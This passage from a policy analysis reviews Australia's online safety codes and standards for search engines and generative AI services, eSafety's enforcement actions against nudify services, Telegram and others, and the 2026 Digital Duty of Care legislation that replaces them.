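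Measure 2(b) also has a gap, because it refers to AI answers and summaries, which are mostly text, while the head terms define child sexual abuse material as "visual depictions". A written answer explaining how to abuse a child would be class 1A material but would not come under measure 2(b). Nor would terrorist propaganda, although Inman Grant had named it as one of her reasons for sending the code back. For both, the search engine has only the general duties in measures 1 and 2 to reduce access to class 1A material.

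According to a note to measure 1, complying with the measure does not prevent someone from finding a specific item of class 1A material by using its web address or other search terms that target its location. This mostly reflects a limit of ranking rather than another weakness in the code, since moving a page down the results does little to stop a person who already knows where it is. The note does not remove the separate duty to block known child sexual abuse material. It also seems not to help a company whose AI generates something illegal, because a new image has no location on the web for the user to target.

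The pace of change is another difficulty. The associations must coordinate a review of the code after it has operated for two years, in other words after March 2026. Microsoft and Google made the March 2023 draft obsolete much faster than that. Until then, the code relies on measure 4, which requires a review before a company adds a risky new feature. The company first judges whether a feature is risky enough to need a review, although eSafety can dispute that judgment later.

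Press reports made the code sound stricter than it is. Dudley-Nicholson's *Search engine rules to ban AI-generated abuse images* reported in March 2024 that the code would ban the use of search companies' AI tools to make deepfakes of illegal material, and that search engines would have to publish annual reports. The code requires companies to take appropriate steps and to report to eSafety on request. Information Age's *AI generated abuse content banned in Australia* reported a maximum fine of A$780,000 a day for companies that did not comply. In the same article, however, Inman Grant said she could seek penalties if a company disobeyed a direction to comply.

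According to Dudley-Nicholson, AI experts welcomed the code but thought more restrictions and better technology were needed. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said the Australian Federal Police had seen a significant increase in illegal AI-generated content. He expected a ban on such images to become easier to apply once companies could digitally watermark what their tools produce. Walsh thought search engines were "an obvious place to start", but that the code would not solve the problem because people can get AI tools in many other ways. The scope clause supports his point, since it does not cover generators that are not part of a search engine, and people could use those to make such images.

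## The codes in force and the law that replaces them, 2024 to 2026

eSafety refused the draft codes for designated internet services and relevant electronic services, largely because of gaps in the detection of known abuse material, and wrote a standard for each instead. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement*, it opened the consultation on 20 November 2023, emailed 201 stakeholders and took comments until 21 December, with extensions on request. It received 51 submissions. eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 Standards* also describes two round tables that December, one for industry and one for civil society groups and academics.

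The Commissioner registered both standards on 21 June 2024. They took effect on 22 December 2024, which was 23 months after Parliament's target date for having a code or standard for every section of the industry.

### DIGI's objections and the final standards

DIGI (2024) made 48 recommendations in a 50-page submission. Its main complaint was that the draft standards differed from the registered codes, often for no clear reason. DIGI argued that companies doing similar things should face broadly similar rules, and that the drafts would create "two inconsistent regimes" for the same material. eSafety was writing standards because it had rejected the industry's versions, so some difference was inevitable. The complaint is stronger for basic definitions, such as what counts as class 1A material, which the drafts also worded differently.

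DIGI's most important requests were about detection. It wanted a technical feasibility test for every duty to detect material, including the one on online storage services. It also wanted the test to cover practical concerns, such as privacy, security and the accuracy of the available tools.

DIGI got much of this. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) does not require providers to use a system or technology to detect known material if doing so is not "technically feasible or reasonably practicable". In its *Fact sheet* (2024), eSafety explains that "reasonably practicable" means weighing obstacles such as cost or a company's business model against the severity of the harm.

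DIGI asked eSafety to rule out four requirements related to encryption, and the final standard rules out three of them. A provider does not have to build a systemic weakness or vulnerability into its service. If the service is end-to-end encrypted, the provider does not have to build a new way to decrypt it or make the encryption less effective. DIGI also asked that the standards not require any company to monitor private communications between users. eSafety did not include this exception, which would almost certainly have undermined the duty on messaging services, because looking for known images in people's messages is a form of monitoring. However, eSafety stated in the *Explanatory Statement* that providers do not have to scan messages proactively for anything except verified child sexual abuse and pro-terror material.

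A provider that relies on one of these exceptions must take "appropriate alternative action". DIGI had asked what this could mean for a fully encrypted service. The standard gives no examples, but it lists factors for deciding what is appropriate, such as how much an action would reduce the risk and whether it is proportionate. The Commissioner can also require a provider to report which technologies it did not use, why, and what it did instead. This is better than the capability test in the refused storage rules, which had no such fallback.

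eSafety gave less ground on terrorist material. DIGI wanted only services with more than 2 million active Australian users to have to look for known pro-terror material, but the standard on designated internet services has no such threshold. DIGI also wanted to exclude files that a user had stored and not shared. Here eSafety went part of the way. A storage service must look at all times for known pro-terror material that people are distributing. For files that people merely store or open, the duty begins only when the provider has reason to suspect that the material is known pro-terror material, that someone in Australia is storing it, and that more than one person has accessed it.

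### Generative AI under the standard

The standard on designated internet services covers many AI tools that the search engine code does not, including most standalone chatbots. How much a provider must do depends on its service's category.

| Category | Definition | Main duties concerning AI |
|---|---|---|
| High impact generative AI service | Uses machine learning models to let users produce material, and is capable of generating synthetic "high impact material" | Prevent the generation of child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and test and adjust models regularly |
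| Model distribution platform | Has a purpose that includes making machine learning models available, and lets users upload them | Require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse, and act when it learns of misuse |
| Enterprise service | Mainly serves an organisation's own activities. Includes suppliers of pre-trained models that business customers build into their services | Notify eSafety of changes that significantly increase the risk, and provide risk documents on request |

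For generative AI services, "high impact material" means films and games that the Classification Board has rated, or would likely rate, X18+ or RC, and publications classified Category 2 Restricted or RC. For pornography and gore sites, the threshold is lower, starting at R18+ for films and games. eSafety says this is because a site devoted to R18+ material is riskier than an AI tool that can merely produce some.

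The first category excludes any service whose controls make the risk of generating high impact material "immaterial". A general chatbot with good safeguards therefore avoids the heaviest duties, but a "nudify" app, which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, usually does not. This gives companies a reason to build safeguards, though each company is the first to judge whether its own are good enough. A chatbot outside the category must still assess its risks, including those from AI-generated material, unless it fits one of the low-risk categories.

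The wording for services inside the category is stricter than the search engine code's "appropriate steps". A high impact AI service must have systems that *prevent* people from generating child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The standard's definitions also include written descriptions of abuse, which the search engine code's specific duty on AI answers leaves out.

The provider must also:

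- detect child sexual abuse material automatically in training data, users' prompts and the model's outputs, and act on it
- make AI outputs distinguishable from other material, for example by embedding information about where they came from
- show prominent warnings to people in Australia who look for images of child sexual abuse
- provide links or information on reporting and support when someone uses terms with known associations to child sexual exploitation material.

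Under a note to these duties, providers that cannot fully see or control the model they use must rely on whatever other measures are available. This will often apply to small companies that build an app on another company's model. The company that supplies the model may count as an enterprise service with very few duties, so neither company may have a strong obligation to fix the model itself.

Some duties depend on a service's size. A high impact AI service must run a yearly programme of investment in safety technology if it averaged at least 1,000,000 monthly active users in Australia over the previous calendar year. For storage services the threshold is 500,000.

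Model distribution platforms do not have to test the models that people upload. Their terms of use must require account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that anyone will use a model to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If a platform becomes aware of such use, it must take appropriate action, such as restricting access to the model. Restricting access does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

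### Enforcement of the Phase 1 rules

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists seven actions between August 2025 and November 2026. Four were under the two Phase 1 standards and three were under later codes on age-restricted material. None was under the six Phase 1 codes that the industry had drafted, and none was against a search engine. The list does not cover eSafety's requests for compliance reports, so a search engine could have received one without appearing there.

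The services that eSafety pursued were mostly in the two sections of the industry that have standards instead of a Phase 1 code. Standards were easier to enforce than codes under the 2021 Act, because eSafety could seek a penalty without first issuing a direction. The enforcement record therefore does not show that everyone has obeyed the six codes.

eSafety took the first action on 20 August 2025, issuing a *Formal warning* (2025) to Bad Kitty's Dad, LDA, which provides the video chat service OmeTV. eSafety found that the company had broken the rules on safety features and settings, and on responding to the Commissioner and referring unresolved complaints to her.

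On 2 September 2025 eSafety warned a UK-based company that ran three of the most widely used nudify services. In the *Formal warning* (2025), the Commissioner classed each service as a high impact generative AI service. She found that the company had no effective systems to deter or disrupt the generation of child sexual exploitation material, or to prevent its AI features from producing it. The company also could not automatically detect child sexual abuse material in the outputs, and it did not give users the required information about eSafety.

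The three services together received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians, according to eSafety, and the company had marketed features such as "schoolgirl" image generation. By November 2025 the company had blocked Australian users. eSafety reported in *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* that the services later returned under new owners, with age checks. Age checks should help with the cases in schools that most concerned eSafety, but they do not stop adults from making the same images. eSafety did not say whether the new owners had fixed the failures it found in September.

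eSafety told Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models, that Australians were downloading models from the site and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. In response, and without a formal warning, Hugging Face changed its terms of service to require all account holders to minimise the risk of misuse of the models they upload. The standard requires almost exactly this of a platform's terms, and Hugging Face must now enforce its new terms.

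eSafety put the maximum penalty in these cases at A$49.5 million. This is exactly five times the A$9.9 million that HSF Kramer gave for breaking a code, which fits the general Australian rule that a court can fine a company up to five times the maximum for an individual.

On 29 July 2026 eSafety began its first Federal Court action under the Phase 1 rules, against the messaging service Telegram. eSafety alleges that Telegram failed to detect and remove pro-terror material, including videos of terrorist executions and mass shootings. It also alleges that Telegram did not properly investigate users' reports or tell people the outcome, and that its terms did not prohibit pro-terror material on every part of the service. The Australian Government said in *eSafety Commissioner's enforcement action against Telegram* that eSafety was seeking up to A$54.6 million. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia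 takes Telegram to court over terrorist content* that Telegram intends to contest the case. The court has not yet decided it.

On 19 August 2026 the games company Roblox gave eSafety an undertaking about three parts of the same standard. It promised to take specified actions to prevent adults from contacting children under 16 without a parent's consent, make younger users' accounts private by default, and let people easily report illegal material. The undertaking concerns future compliance and is not a finding that Roblox broke the rules.

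### New names and the age-restricted codes

eSafety now calls the Phase 1 rules the Unlawful Material Codes and Standards. The second phase produced the Age-Restricted Material Codes, which cover pornography and other material unsuitable for children. The drafting method was the same, starting with notices to the industry associations in July 2024, and the Commissioner registered nine codes. Those for search engines, hosting services and internet carriage services took effect on 27 December 2025, and the other six on 9 March 2026.

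This time the industry's code for designated internet services dealt with generative AI directly. eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) shows that the code uses the category "high impact generative AI service", which eSafety had written into its own standard two years earlier. Services that can generate sexually explicit material must use age checks to keep children out. That would include any AI companion (a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner) that can produce such material.

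According to CADE's *Australia orders AI nudify platform to strengthen child protection measures*, eSafety first used these codes against a nudify service based in Argentina that had not responded when eSafety tried to contact it. On 19 May 2026, eSafety gave the company 14 days to stop children from using the service. The company withdrew that service and two related ones from Australia until it had suitable age checks. In June, eSafety issued a direction to another nudify provider, which promised to comply. eSafety said that by then the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had either left the country or taken steps to comply.

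The age-restricted codes probably gave eSafety an easier case to prove, because anyone who opens the site can see that an age check is missing. A case under the Phase 1 standard depends on what the AI can generate and how well its safeguards work.

In the same announcement, eSafety said it was examining whether search engines and app stores, which Inman Grant called "key gatekeepers", were meeting their obligations over nudify services. These services had attracted hundreds of thousands of visits a month from Australia while the search engine code was in force, so the question is fair. But a nudify site is not necessarily class 1 material in itself, and a code about illegal material in search results may give eSafety little power over links to a tool that people use to make such material.

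### The Digital Duty of Care

While eSafety was enforcing these rules, the government was preparing to replace them. It planned a Digital Duty of Care, a general duty on online services to protect their users. In *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), the Australian Government listed five principles behind the plan, including clarity for companies, less regulatory complexity, more accountability and flexibility to cope with new technology. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* adds, citing an independent review of the 2021 Act, that a duty of care would bring Australia closer to the main overseas regimes, which would simplify compliance and reduce costs for international companies.

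In *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, a committee of the Parliament of Australia reported that many of the people who gave evidence on protecting children online had doubts about the codes.

The Australian Government released the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* as an exposure draft on 8 September 2026. It allowed two weeks for public comment, less than half the 30 days that the 2021 Act requires for a single industry code. Schedule 2 of the draft creates the duty of care, and Schedule 3 repeals the industry codes and standards under Division 7 of Part 9 of the 2021 Act. Both schedules start 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law.

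Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026. If the final Act keeps the draft's timetable, the codes and standards will remain in force until late November 2027 at the earliest, so a major rewrite of the search engine code after its two-year review would have little point. Australian law normally preserves liability for breaches that happened before a repeal, so repeal alone should not end the case against Telegram. The Act's transitional provisions could change either conclusion.

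*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) describes the main duties in the law as passed. Companies must detect and reduce risks from harmful content, assess their risks in writing every year, and give under-18s more protection from pornography and material on suicide and eating disorders. They must also identify major design changes that create new harms, and let users opt out of algorithmic feeds.

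The possible fines grew between the draft and the final law. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) put the draft's maximum at A$109 million, about twice what eSafety is seeking from Telegram. Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026) reported that the law as passed allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue and gives users a right to sue platforms. ABC News's *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported that fines for the largest companies could reach billions of dollars.

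Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that the new duty applies to AI chatbot providers. A general duty could remove much of the difference between the rules for AI in a search page and those for the same model in a separate app, but its effect will depend on how specifically the new safety standards address AI.

The exposure draft also dealt more directly with nudify services in search results. It would let the Commissioner order a search engine or app store to remove links to an app or website, normally within 24 hours, if she is satisfied that its predominant purpose or use is to generate fake nudes. A general image generator that people only sometimes use that way would not qualify. Search companies and app stores could appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

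Other notices in the draft would require search engines to remove links to intimate images, cyberbullying of children and abuse of adults, but only after the Commissioner had issued a removal notice for the material itself. These powers would start the day after Royal Assent, a year before the draft would repeal the codes.

### Reactions to the replacement

In its submission to the review of the 2021 Act, DIGI said that more than 285 industry participants had been involved in developing the industry codes over 21 months. A single duty could address DIGI's complaints about the Act's industry sections and about inconsistent rules for similar services, but companies would lose some of the certainty that numbered measures written by their own associations gave them.

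Political opposition to the exposure draft focused on free speech. In *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*, the Liberal Party argued that the draft did too little to protect speech and journalism and gave the Communications Minister too much power. Mallesons also said the draft might chill free expression. The concern about ministerial power has some basis, because by Mallesons' description the Minister could direct which tools companies must give their users, whereas an independent Commissioner decided on the codes.

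The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) made the opposite criticism, that the duty was too narrow. The draft defined a safe online environment in terms of harmful content and conduct, so the duty was unlikely to cover risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, which the European Union's Digital Services Act addresses. The Office of Impact Analysis recorded a concern from the government's own department that small or low-risk services might think they had to comply with the new duty when they did not consider themselves regulated under the existing Act. In response, the department proposed that the regulator contact the industry before the duty starts and match the obligations to each service's risk.
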